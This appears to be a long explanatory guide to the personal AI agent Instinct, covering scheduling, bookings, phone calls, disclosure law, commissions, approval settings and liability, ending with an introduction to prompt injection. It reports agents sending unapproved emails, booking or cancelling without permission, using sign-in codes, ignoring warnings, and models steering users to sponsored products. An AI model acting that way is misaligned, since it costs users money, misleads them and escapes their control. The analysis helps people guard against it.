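The agent can now tell Ana that Northway has confirmed all 1,900 points. It can't check whether they have reached her account because she hasn't shared her Northway password, so she checks the balance herself in the airline's app.

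## Scheduling, booking and telephoning businesses

In *Una mirada escéptica a los asistentes personales IA*, Muñoz (2026) reproduces the list of jobs that Instinct sent him during setup in September. The calendar jobs on the list were scheduling meetings, spotting overlaps, moving events and sending timely reminders. The company has not explained how the agent does these jobs, so the steps below are inferred from how Google Calendar works with outside software.

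### Finding a time and keeping it

Suppose a user texts, "Find 45 minutes with Marcus next week." The agent's software sends Google the dates and the calendars to check. With the narrowest permission, Google returns only the busy periods, such as Tuesday from 9:00 to 10:30, without titles or guests. The software removes those periods from the user's working hours and discards any gap shorter than 45 minutes. If Marcus works at the same company and shares his free and busy times, the software can check his calendar too and keep only the times when both people are free. Otherwise the agent has to email him a few slots and wait for a reply.

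An offered slot stays empty in the calendar until somebody accepts it. If the agent offers Tuesday at eleven to both Marcus and a client, both may say yes. Human assistants often avoid this by putting a temporary entry in each slot they offer and deleting the unused ones later. A user can ask the agent to do the same.

Once Marcus has chosen, the agent creates the event with a title, a start and end, a time zone, a place or video link, and the guests' addresses. The software also has to specify whether Google should email the guests, both when the agent creates an event and when it moves one. A guest who isn't told about a move may turn up at the old time. If a meeting repeats weekly, "Move Tuesday's call to Wednesday" could mean one call or the whole series. If someone else organised the meeting, the user normally can't move it for everybody, so the agent has to ask the organiser.

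Time-zone errors are easy to miss because the message in the chat looks reasonable. London is usually five hours ahead of New York, but from October 25 to November 1, 2026 it was only four hours ahead, because British clocks went back a week before American ones. An agent that assumed five hours would have scheduled that week's calls an hour off. Converting times with ordinary software is safer than having the language model calculate them, but the result will still be wrong if the agent picks the wrong zone. If a user in Chicago asks for "lunch on Thursday at one" and will be in Denver that day, the agent has to notice the trip and use Denver time.

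Most calendars also leave out travel time. A meeting that ends at 3:00 doesn't overlap with one that starts at 3:00, even if they are 40 minutes apart by car. A search of free and busy times can't detect the problem because Google's results don't include locations.

Double bookings often happen because a calendar wrongly shows time as free. Google Calendar usually marks all-day entries as free, so a week-long entry labelled "Rome" may not block any time. The user may also keep work appointments on a second calendar that the agent can't see.

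An agent with full reading access may tell other people too much. To explain why Tuesday is impossible, it could write "She has a scan at the hospital" when "She isn't free" would do. It could also add an event with a revealing title to a calendar that colleagues can read. An agent that sees only free and busy times never receives the reason, but it can't allow for travel or judge which meeting would be easier to move. Users who want those abilities can give the agent full reading access and a standing instruction never to give reasons.

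### When both people use Instinct

If both people use Instinct, their agents can arrange a meeting without email. In the interview that 虎嗅网 republished, Shinn gives the example of two people who keep missing each other because one is travelling and the other is busy. Either can ask for a meeting this week, and their agents find a time in the background. *硅谷最火00后，讲透了AI助理的5个非共识观点* (2026), an article about the same interview from the Chinese venture-capital news site 投中网, adds that the agents can agree on a place for lunch and add the meeting to the calendar. According to Dotson, the agents can also send each other PDFs, images and spreadsheets.

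Shinn's most elaborate example is a group of six friends whose agents plan an outing every week. The agents compare the friends' free times and shared interests, including what they have been playing on Spotify, and choose an event. Once, the agents also ordered a large Uber, worked out the pickup order and alerted each person a few minutes before the car arrived.

These descriptions come from a founder, and nobody seems to have published an independent test. The trust network's permissions limit what each agent can ask for, and Shinn says a user's agent raises an alarm and blocks the request if another agent tries to use calendar access to reach other private information. But permitted questions can still reveal a lot. For example, an agent allowed to ask about free times can ask about every hour of the month and learn that a colleague is never available on Thursday afternoons.

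It is also unclear how two agents settle a conflict, such as when each user wants to meet near their own office. For now, most meetings will involve someone without Instinct, which has just over 100,000 users according to 投中网. Outside a few circles in the technology industry, the agent will usually have to email or call.

### Dinner for four on a Friday at seven

The booking below is an example based on abilities that Instinct or its users have described and on ordinary restaurant practice. Leila, the restaurant and its terms are fictional.

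On Monday, November 16, Leila texts, "Dinner for four on Friday at seven, somewhere Italian." The agent can work out that Friday is November 20, that seven means the evening and that her calendar is free from six. But it can't tell whether the four include her, how much she wants to spend or whether anyone has an allergy, so it asks all three questions in one message. Leila replies, "Four with me, one vegetarian, under $60 each, near my office."

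The number of guests is worth checking. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026), Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the New York restaurant Golden Steer, says AI bookings have the most errors and are the most likely to be cancelled. One example is an agent booking a table for five for a party of two. Signorelli was talking about AI agents in general.

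The agent then searches for Italian restaurants near the office and reads their menus and opening hours. It also has to open each restaurant's booking page, because a web search rarely shows which tables are free. It offers Leila two places, and she picks Osteria Bruna. The agent should wait for her choice before booking. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays a complaint on X from a man in Los Angeles who had to pay a $200 cancellation fee for a table Instinct booked without his permission.

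Next the agent chooses between the restaurant's website and its phone number.

| | Website form | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Suits | Standard bookings with visible free tables | Large groups, allergies, waiting lists, unusual requests |
| Card details | The agent types them in | The agent reads them aloud, or staff send a payment link |
| Proof of the booking | Usually a reference number and an email | The word of whoever answered, unless staff send a message |
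| Common problems | The site blocks agents, or the form changes | Nobody answers, staff mishear a name or time, or they refuse to talk to an AI |

The choice increasingly depends on which businesses accept agents. Direct Message News reports that the booking platform Resy temporarily suspended a user's account after Instinct flooded it with reservation attempts. Faisal's *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (2026) reports that Resy has banned bots because agents that constantly refresh its pages had swarmed restaurants. Other websites are doing the same. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report on the trend by *The Verge*, which mentions Instinct. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (2026) describes policies against agents at eBay and other businesses, which some users still get around. These workarounds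 are risky because the platform may suspend the user's account, along with any bookings in it.

Osteria Bruna takes bookings through a form on its own website that doesn't require an account, so the agent uses the form. If the site required a sign-in, the agent would need Leila's password, and perhaps a one-time code from her email, or would have to open an account with its own email address. The agent enters Leila's phone number on the form because restaurants often text guests the day before to confirm they are still coming, and may give the table to someone else if the text goes to a number that nobody checks.

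The form also asks for a card. Osteria Bruna charges $25 a head if guests cancel with less than 24 hours' notice, so Leila could owe $100. Some restaurants only save the card for this purpose. Others place a hold, where the bank sets the amount aside so the customer can't spend it, even if the restaurant never takes the money.

It is unclear how Instinct enters a card number in a form like this. Instinct collects card details through an outside payment processor, according to its privacy policy. Such processors usually let a company charge a card without handling the number, but a restaurant's form requires it. The agent's software might store the full number in the vault or use a substitute number from a card issuer. The bank may also ask the cardholder, especially in Europe, to approve the payment in the bank's app, which the agent can't do from its cloud computer.

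A user who doesn't want to share a card can let the agent do everything up to the payment. Muñoz sent Instinct a photo of a handwritten list of supplies for a child's music lessons. The agent found shops that sold everything and offered to fill the basket, at which point the buyer can take over. Many users seem willing to share a card, though. Shinn says in Huxiu's *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026) that about 40% of users link a personal card after roughly three weeks.

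After submitting the form, the agent waits for a confirmation email, because some restaurants treat a form only as a request. When the email arrives with a reference number, the agent checks the date, time and number of guests against Leila's request. It then texts her the address and the deadline for free cancellation, Thursday at 7 p.m.

The agent adds an event to Leila's calendar from 7:00 to 9:00 on Friday, with the address and reference number, and sets a reminder for Thursday at noon. Leila gives it her friends' email addresses, so it invites them. The guests can read the event's description, so the agent leaves out her budget.

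On Thursday at three, two of the friends are ill, and Leila texts, "What happens if I cancel dinner?" An agent can mistake her question for an instruction. Direct Message News describes a user who asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight. Instinct cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. The cause is not public, but some websites show the fee only after the customer clicks "Cancel booking", and an agent that clicks to read the terms may not know whether a confirmation page will follow.

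Leila's agent can avoid that risk because the terms are in the confirmation email. The agent tells her she can cancel for free until seven, and she replies, "Cancel it." It cancels on the website, waits for an email confirming the cancellation, and then deletes the calendar event and has Google notify the guests. If it deleted only the event, the restaurant would still hold the table and could charge the $100.

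The agent doesn't need to give the restaurant a reason for its request. Barmann quotes Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, who has noticed AI-written emails that appeal to staff's sympathy, such as by asking to change a table for six "because someone is dying".

### What changes with flights and hotels

Travel bookings cost more and are harder to undo. Bhatia had Instinct shortlist hotels and Airbnbs for a bachelor trip, which carries little risk because the user still makes the choice. But a search can lead quickly to a purchase. Yang reports in *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* that when the investor Yuechen Zhao asked Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com, the agent also offered to fill in the booking form.

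In Shinn's New York example, the agent checks the calendar before it books anything, according to Huxiu. This helps avoid clashes with the user's other plans, but each purchase still depends on the others. If the user books a non-refundable hotel and the flight then sells out, the user may lose the money spent on the hotel. A careful agent finds a workable combination before buying anything, then starts with the part that would be hardest to replace.

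Fares can change while the user is deciding. For example, the agent might text the user about a $310 seat and get a "yes" 20 minutes later, when the fare has risen to $365. If the agent books anyway, the user pays more than they agreed to, but if it asks again after every change, it may never catch the fare. The user can avoid this by setting a limit in advance, such as "Book it if the total is under $350, including one suitcase." The limit mentions the suitcase because the cheapest fares often exclude it.

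Refund rights depend on the ticket, where the user buys it and how soon the trip is. Under US rules, airlines must let customers either cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold a fare for 24 hours without paying. The rule covers bookings made directly with the airline at least seven days before departure, so it wouldn't help a traveller who needs to be in New York tonight, though mistakes are more likely in a rushed booking. In the EU, the 14-day right to withdraw from an online purchase doesn't cover flights or hotel stays on fixed dates.

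Hotels often sell the same room at two rates, a lower one that is nonrefundable and a higher one with free cancellation. An agent told to find the lowest price will choose the nonrefundable rate unless the user also mentions that plans may change. The deadline for free cancellation is usually in the hotel's local time, so it can fall on the previous day for a traveller in another time zone.

The name on an international ticket also has to match the passport, and an agent may know its user only from chats and emails. If everyone calls her Kate Moreno, the agent's notes may not show that the name on her passport is Katherine Moreno Ruiz. Airlines will often correct a small spelling mistake, but many charge for larger changes or refuse to transfer a ticket to a different person. It helps if the agent repeats each traveller's full name and date of birth before it pays, especially for companions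 whose documents it has never seen.

### Phone calls

Instinct has its own phone line, so it doesn't need the user's phone. Dotson describes a "phone concierge" that the company built in the months before September 28 to handle restaurant reservations, doctor's appointments, cancellations and disputed bills.

Instinct has not described how its calls work. In a typical phone agent, software turns the other person's speech into text, a language model produces a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Some newer models take in and produce sound directly, which shortens the pauses. The agent also has to get through recorded menus, wait on hold and recognise voicemail. Afterwards it sends the user a short report.

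The agent can handle most requests that staff would take from any caller, such as booking a table, changing a time or asking about step-free access. It has more difficulty when the business needs to know who is calling. A bank or insurer may insist on speaking to the account holder, and a clinic may refuse to discuss anything beyond the appointment. The user could give the agent their date of birth and a security answer, but the agent would then be passing a security check meant for the customer.

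A call also leaves less proof than a form. Staff can hear "fifteen" as "fifty" or write down the wrong name, and the user has only the agent's summary. The agent can largely solve this by asking for a text or email confirmation during the call. For matters that can wait, writing may work better than calling. Huxiu retells Shinn's story of a couple who appeared on the big screen at the US Open tennis tournament and wanted the clip. Instinct spent 18 hours emailing the organisers, looking for recordings and asking customer service until it reached the staff who edited the video.

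The people who answer these calls don't always welcome them. Faisal describes a call to Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, from what sounded like a very realistic human. When Strauss asked if he was speaking to a bot, the caller said it was "an AI booking process", and he told it never to call again. It is not known which company's agent made the call.

People may make some of the calls for AI assistants. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was testing the use of human contractors to place calls for Muse. Instinct's privacy policy allows it to engage third parties on a user's behalf, but this may only mean hiring service providers, such as plumbers, and the policy doesn't show that people make Instinct's calls.

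### Laws on identifying an AI caller

Strauss had to ask, but in the EU an AI caller should normally identify itself first. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, covers companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people. They must build these systems so that people are clearly informed that they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins.

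The duty doesn't apply if, in the circumstances, it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. An agent with a robotic voice might be exempt, but one that a restaurateur takes for a human would not. There is also an exception for systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, but it isn't relevant to restaurant bookings.

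The Act covers providers outside the EU if they put a system on the EU market or into service there, or if people use its output in the EU. So it would probably cover a call from an American company's agent to a restaurant in Lyon. As Constantin points out, the person who answers doesn't have to be the company's customer. A grace period that ran until December 2 covered only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on sale.

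Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act sets the maximum at the lower figure. Instinct had 14 employees in October, according to Huxiu, and has disclosed no revenue. If it counts as a small company despite its $10 billion valuation, its maximum fine could be very low.

Constantin reports that Instinct has not said whether it operates in Europe, but it seems to have users there. Muñoz, who appears to live in Spain, joined through a colleague's invitation and had Instinct email three air-conditioning firms from its own address to ask for quotes. Article 50 isn't limited to phone calls, so a person who reads and answers such an email may have the same right to know. It is unclear whether those emails mentioned an AI, or whether Instinct's calls begin with an announcement. A user can request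 an announcement with a standing instruction such as "Start every call by telling them you're an AI assistant calling for me."

The United States has no general federal duty like Article 50. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers generally need consent before using an artificial voice to call a mobile phone, and the rules on home lines are strictest for marketing. These limits don't cover most calls to business landlines. A small restaurant that publishes a mobile number for bookings has arguably agreed to calls about bookings, but perhaps not to other calls.

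The commission's rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin with the name of the person or business responsible for the call. "I'm calling for Leila Haddad" might satisfy this requirement without mentioning AI. In August 2024, the commission proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices, which suggests that the existing rules didn't require it.

California has two laws on disclosing AI, but neither clearly covers a phone call to book a table. One, in force since 2019, bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. It applies to online accounts, so a phone call probably falls outside it. The other has, since 2025, required callers who use automatic equipment to play recorded messages to disclose an AI-generated voice. It was aimed at recorded announcements and fits a two-way conversation poorly. California's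 recording law is more likely to matter. It requires everyone's consent before a caller records a confidential conversation, so Instinct would need to consider it if the company keeps the audio of its calls.

### Who pays

Shinn wants to fund the assistant through commissions from merchants. According to 投中网, Shinn considered charging users $100 a month but dropped the idea in order to offer the assistant free to a billion people. It is unclear how much commission Instinct already collects.

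虎嗅网 puts spending through the agent at an annual rate of more than $1 billion, about half of it for travel. With just over 100,000 users, that comes to nearly $10,000 each per year, which 投中网 compares with average US consumer spending of about $60,000. But the early users included many investors and founders, who travel more than most people.

A yearly rate is also a projection of a recent day's or month's spending over 12 months, not a year of actual sales. One billion dollars a year is about $2.7 million a day. If payments had always grown by 10% a day, the recent pace that 投中网 reports, users would have spent a total of only about $30 million through Instinct.

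Shinn rejects advertising because future agents may be too persuasive for their users to resist, and an agent funded by advertisers could talk people into buying things they don't need. He argues that a commission would reward Instinct for finding people what they want, since the company would earn money only when a user completes a purchase. Huxiu reports that he compares this model with Apple Pay and American Express. American Express takes its share from the merchant, but Apple collects its Apple Pay fee from the banks that issue the cards.

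More importantly, the comparison leaves out the fact that both companies earn their fees after the customer has chosen a shop, whereas Instinct often helps make the choice. Shinn estimates that luxury hotels would pay 20% to 30% for a booking. If one suitable hotel costs $400 and pays 25%, and another costs $320 and pays 10%, Instinct would earn $100 from the first and only $32 from the second, even though the user would be better off with the second.

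Commissions also earn Instinct nothing when its agent advises a user not to buy anything or saves them money by cancelling a forgotten subscription. The company would have to treat such work as a way to keep users who later book hotels.

The research firm Sacra argues in *Trust First Agent Monetization* that steering users towards higher-commission merchants would conflict with the assistant's role as their representative and could undermine trust. Users who feel cheated can leave and revoke access to their card and mailbox, but only if they notice the steering. They may not notice if the agent texts them two hotels and leaves out a cheaper one.

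Language models can steer people in this way. Landes reports in *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers* on research from Princeton and the University of Washington in which 15 of 23 models recommended expensive sponsored products over cheaper alternatives. The result shows that a model won't reliably put the user first when the company behind it has something to gain. The researchers were testing models with sponsors, though, and Instinct has ruled out advertising, so this doesn't mean its agent is biased.

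The pressure to sell could grow as Instinct reaches ordinary households. Muñoz doubts that commissions from someone who books two restaurants and one trip a year can cover the cost of a virtual computer and a long-running agent. A $2,000 trip at an average commission of 10% would bring in $200 a year, a sixth of what the $100 monthly subscription would have earned. Airlines usually pay much less than hotels, so the figure could be lower. Instinct could make up the difference with cheaper computing, but it could also encourage people to buy more.

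Users would probably notice this first in shopping suggestions. Some people ask for them, including those who have the agent propose three new outfits a day. Others may get them without asking, since Instinct's privacy policy allows it to use contact details to tell users about products or services that may interest them. A message about a hotel sale could then be either help with a planned trip or a promotion, and the two may look the same in the chat.

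Instinct could reduce the conflict by charging every merchant the same commission rate, ranking options without regard to commissions, or showing the commission beside each suggestion. It has not announced any of these. Asking the agent whether it earns a commission may not help, because the language model might not have that information. For an expensive purchase, the user can ask for links to the five cheapest options that meet the requirements and compare the prices on another site before agreeing.

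## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

Bhatia was still working on the wording of a reply to a company's PR representative when Instinct's agent sent it. He had let the agent read his mail and help him answer it, but he had not approved this reply. He says nothing particularly bad happened, but the email could have contained a promise he meant to take out, and he had no way to recall it.

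The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of Moxxie Ventures, had also connected her email. One night in the summer of 2026, Instinct sent a message in her name without checking with her. She called the message "innocuous" in a public post, but the incident damaged her trust in the product. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* reproduces the post, which does not make clear whether she had asked for a draft or the agent had started on its own.

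Another tester, Anita Kirkovska, was worried when Instinct took a sign-up code from her email to finish a reservation on Resy. She had presumably asked for the table and let the agent read her mail, and she reported no loss. It is harder to say whether the agent overstepped here. Websites send one-time codes to check that the person signing up controls the mailbox, and the agent passed that check in her place. Shinn presents the same ability as a feature when the agent cancels subscriptions. But someone who asks for a table hasn't necessarily agreed to a new account, with its own terms and marketing emails.

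The $200 restaurant fee is the clearest financial loss. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, cites a *Forbes* report that the investor Jason Yeh had only asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked one. Yeh is probably the Los Angeles man in the earlier account of this fee. The agent went a step beyond the request, as it did with Bhatia's email.

These are only a few cases among more than 100,000 users, and nobody has published how often such errors happen. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, classes the early reports as a hazard rather than an incident because they documented no actual harm. That description fits the emails but not Yeh's fee. Many errors probably go unnoticed. Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, cites the security firm Manifold's public record of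 59 agent incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59.

Other companies' agents may have the same problem. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) relays one user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. Vogel mentions an agent that phoned a bank to file a complaint without authorisation.

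### A rule in the chat or a lock in the software

After the incident, Bhatia told Instinct to always ask for his permission. Stanton told the agent it had broken her trust and then disconnected her email. Her solution is less convenient but more reliable, because without access the agent can't send email from her account, even if it concludes that she wants it to.

Bhatia's rule is a standing instruction. Even if the software retrieves it in time, the language model still has to decide how to apply it. For example, it must decide whether "always ask" covers a reply the user has just dictated, and whether "sounds good" counts as permission. The model will usually get this right, but when it doesn't, nothing stops the email from being sent.

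A written rule makes the agent more likely to ask but doesn't guarantee that it will, even if the rule is in capital letters. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a July 2025 case in which an agent from the coding company Replit ignored 11 warnings in capital letters to leave a customer's system alone. Current models follow instructions better, but they can still ignore a rule.

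An enforced approval step works even if the model has lost the instruction to ask first or never received it. When the model issues a command to send an email, ordinary software holds the command, shows the user the recipients and the text, and sends the email only if the user approves.

Such a step can be badly built, though. The approval has to apply to one exact message, so the software asks again if the agent later changes a recipient or a sentence. The software also needs a reliable way to recognise a yes. A button is unambiguous, but in a text conversation the company may have a language model interpret the reply, which brings back the problem with "sounds good". The step also has to cover every route to the same result. Requiring approval on the Gmail connection doesn't prevent an unapproved email if the agent can open Gmail in its browser and click "Send" there.

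Instinct clearly accepts standing instructions, but whether it offers enforced approvals is less certain. The gatekeeping system that Shinn has mentioned may provide them, but the company does not appear to have published which actions trigger it or whether users can add their own. Under the privacy policy, the agent's access depends on "the permissions you grant", but permission to read a mailbox is not approval of a particular email. The gatekeeper, in whatever form it had at the time, did not stop Bhatia's reply to the PR representative. It may not have covered ordinary replies, or it may have wrongly treated something he wrote as approval.

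Some rival products make the approval step visible. Zeeb says Vellum's own assistant shows an "Allow or Deny" prompt labeled with the level of risk and refuses sensitive actions by default. He also considers it a strength that Instinct continues where most assistants stop to confirm. Both views are reasonable, since approving every click could take as much effort as making the booking.

Until Instinct documents such a step, users can get part of the same protection from other companies:

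- Google will reject any attempt to send mail with a token that permits only reading, if Instinct accepts such a limited link. The agent could still write from its own address.
- A bank will decline a purchase above the limit on a prepaid or virtual card. This caps the loss but doesn't prevent a bad purchase below the limit.
- Many sites let users get sign-in codes from an authenticator app on their phone instead of by email. The agent then has to ask for the code, which works as an approval step.

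### What to approve

Digital Applied argues that the choice between asking and acting should depend on whether the action can be undone. That is a good starting point, but a personal assistant should also consider the cost and whether other people are affected. A $3 bus ticket isn't worth asking about, even if it can't be refunded. An email may cost nothing and still embarrass someone else. A workable rule is that the agent may act alone if the user can easily undo the action, would hardly notice the cost, and is the only person affected. Otherwise, the agent should normally ask.

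| Action | Can the user undo it? | What an error could cost | Who else it affects | Suggested setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, summarising, labelling mail | Yes | A missed message | Nobody | Act alone |
| Adding an event without guests | Yes | A missed appointment | Nobody | Act alone and report |
| Confirming a time with a friend | Only by writing again | Brief confusion | One forgiving person | Act alone and report |
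| Emailing a stranger, an employer or a group | No | Reputation or privacy | The recipients | Ask, showing every recipient |
| Booking a table with free cancellation | Until the deadline | The late fee | The restaurant and guests | Ask, showing the deadline |
| Buying something or cancelling a flight | Often not | The price or the lost fare | Fellow travellers | Ask, showing the total or the fee |
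| Using a one-time code, resetting a password, sharing a file | Sometimes | Control of an account | Anyone whose data is in it | Ask every time |

The email to a friend slightly breaks the rule, because it affects someone else and can't be recalled. The agent may still send it without asking because a second message fixes most mistakes of this kind. People whose friends are also their clients may want a stricter setting.

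Vogel similarly argues for specific permissions. She says access to an inbox shouldn't automatically let an assistant send from it, and she wants safeguards before it spends money, changes who can use an account or shares sensitive data.

In Instinct, a user would have to put most of this into a standing instruction, such as "Ask me before you email anyone new, spend money, cancel anything or use a sign-in code. Show me the recipients or the total. Only 'send it' or 'buy it' means yes." That instruction's last sentence would have helped if Instinct took one of Bhatia's comments on the draft as permission. A short rule with concrete triggers also leaves the model less to interpret than "be careful with important emails".

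### What approvals cost

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent sends 30 emails a week and 1% of them contain an error the user would have wanted to stop. That is about 16 bad emails out of 1,560 a year. If the user reviews each email before it is sent and catches 90% of the errors, about 1.6 bad emails a year still go out. At ten seconds per email, the reviews take about 4.3 hours a year.

Checking takes five minutes a week and stops 14 bad emails a year, which is between 18 and 19 minutes for each one. For most people this seems worthwhile. The larger burden may be the 30 interruptions a week and the delay when a message waits overnight for approval.

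A user could instead approve only purchases and emails to people they have never written to. Say five of the 30 weekly emails are first contacts. The benefit depends on whether errors are spread evenly or are more common with strangers, because the agent has no earlier messages from which to learn the right tone or check the address. The last row of the table assumes an error rate of 4% for first contacts and 0.4% for other emails, which gives the same total of about 16 errors.

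| What the user approves | Emails reviewed per year | Time per year | Bad emails still sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 15.6 |
| Every email | 1,560 | 4.3 hours | 1.6 |
| First contacts, errors spread evenly | 260 | 43 minutes | 13.3 |
| First contacts, errors mostly with strangers | 260 | 43 minutes | 6.2 |

If errors are spread evenly, approving only first contacts saves time just because the user checks fewer emails, and each bad email caught still takes 18 to 19 minutes of checking. If errors are concentrated in emails to strangers, that falls to under five minutes, but the user still lets through about four times as many bad emails as someone who checks every email. The rule also misses some of the worst mistakes, such as a message sent to the wrong Sam when the user knows both, or a careless reply to the user's manager, because neither is a first contact.

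Purchases are a simpler case. Approving one a week means 52 approvals a year, which take about nine minutes in total. With the same 1% error rate and 90% catch rate, the user would stop roughly one bad purchase every two years. If each would have cost $200, as Yeh's table did, the approvals would save about $94 a year on average.

A user can replace the assumed 1% with their own figure by reviewing every draft at first and counting those that need correction. But even if the first hundred drafts are all fine, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean 47 bad emails a year.

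### Approving by habit

The 90% catch rate holds only if the user reads each draft before approving it. With a 1% error rate, they will see about 99 good drafts for every bad one, or one bad draft every three weeks or so, and people soon stop reading when errors are that rare.

Digital Applied cites research on computer warnings that suggests the same. In a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. A 2020 review in *Frontiers in Psychology* reported that attention declines after only two or three exposures. The comparison with email approvals is imperfect because many of the browser warnings were false alarms, and people probably care more about an email sent in their own name. Design also matters, since users in the 2013 study clicked through only about a third of Firefox's equivalent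 warnings.

If an Instinct user approved 70% of drafts unread and caught 90% of the errors in the rest, they would stop only 27% of the bad emails and approve about 11 a year. If errors are mostly with strangers, requiring approval only for first contacts and reading those drafts with full attention would work better. The case for fewer approvals is therefore stronger than in the first calculation, at least for people who know they will stop reading.

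The agent can also make a problem easier to catch by putting it at the start of the request. A user is unlikely to miss "To: Priya, plus three people you didn't mention", but could overlook the extra names if the agent repeated the whole email. Routine replies can wait for one review at the end of the day, when the user has time to read them. For large purchases, a user can tell the agent to accept only a reply that repeats the amount, such as "yes, 340", which is difficult to type without noticing the price.

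Asking for approval also doesn't protect the user if the request misdescribes the action. If the agent asks "Shall I check the cancellation terms?" and then clicks a button that cancels the flight, the user has approved only the check. The same applies when an outsider's email has misled the agent, which the next section covers.

### Who has to honour the agreement

Under Instinct's terms of service, as Zeeb described them in August 2026, the user appoints the service as their agent, authorizes it to make binding deals, and takes responsibility for the consequences. Captain Compliance quotes the wording on deals as "agreements, commitments, or transactions". Disputes with the company go to binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, and users give up the right to join a class action. Companies often revise such terms, so it is worth reading the current version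 before linking a card.

The restaurant or airline isn't a party to those terms, so whether the user owes it money depends on general contract law. There, "agent" has a narrower meaning than in the technology industry. It means a person or company that can commit someone else, the principal, to a contract. Direct Message News points out that a language model connected to a payment card is neither a person nor a company. American law generally treats software as a tool of the person who uses it, so the user isn't released from an obligation just because the software isn't a legal person.

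Two US statutes deal with such tools directly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody looked at the terms, and a program can form one with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

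Attribution is easy when the agent follows instructions. If a user texts "Book it" and the agent accepts a $100 cancellation charge on the booking page, the user almost certainly owes the $100 if they cancel late. Yeh's case is harder because he could argue that he authorised a search, not a booking. The restaurant could answer that it received an ordinary reservation with his name and card, from software he had chosen and equipped to make bookings. The broad authority in Instinct's terms would support the restaurant, but those terms are an agreement with Instinct, and his text message is better evidence of what he wanted. The outcome is uncertain because there is little case law on personal AI agents that exceed a request.

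The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also has a rule on mistakes, but it may not help when the user's own agent makes one. A person can sometimes cancel the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated form, if that agent gave them no chance to correct it. A mistake by the user's own agent isn't an error the user made personally, and most checkout pages let the buyer review the order anyway.

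Card protections have a similar gap. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a use isn't unauthorised if the person had actual, implied or apparent authority to make it. A bank may conclude that a customer who gave Instinct the card also gave it that authority. For debit cards, federal rules generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card details to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use them. These rules were written with people in mind, and it is unclear how banks will apply them to software. A user who withdraws the agent's permission to pay should therefore tell the bank as well as Instinct.

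The user might instead try to recover the money from Instinct. The terms make this difficult, but Vogel notes that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. The law, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so a user whose agent harms somebody else can't rely on that defence either. It doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and Instinct could still argue that the user's instruction was ambiguous or that the terms put the risk on the user. Vogel also mentions a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage, though it would probably do little for someone with an unwanted restaurant booking.

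A user's permission may not be enough for the business the agent is dealing with. In October, financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, then said the bank would not admit outside agents it had not vetted. The White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly. By Vogel's account, both have a point. A customer can let an agent act for them, but that doesn't oblige the bank to deal with it.

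When an agent makes a deal the user didn't want, acting quickly matters more than these legal questions, because many bookings can be cancelled free of charge for a few hours or days. Waiting, or using what the agent bought, can count as accepting the deal. The user should promptly tell the merchant that they didn't approve the purchase, and keep a screenshot of the conversation with Instinct. A message that asks only for "open tables on Friday" is the best evidence that the user never asked for a booking.

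## When an email or web page tries to instruct the agent

Instinct's agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email, and anyone can publish a web page or a restaurant review. Most of this text is harmless, but some may contain an instruction meant for the agent, such as a request to forward other messages from the mailbox. This is called a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent carries out the request as though its user had made it.

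### Why a model can take an email for an order

When a user texts, "Summarise today's mail," a typical agent's software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails, in that order, into one long text. The language model processes all of it at once, so a sentence a stranger wrote in an email reaches the model in the same text as the user's request.

Developers label the parts of the model's input and train models to give a user's words more authority than an email's. A good model usually gets this right. But it reads the labels as part of the same text, and no other software enforces them, just as none enforces a standing instruction.

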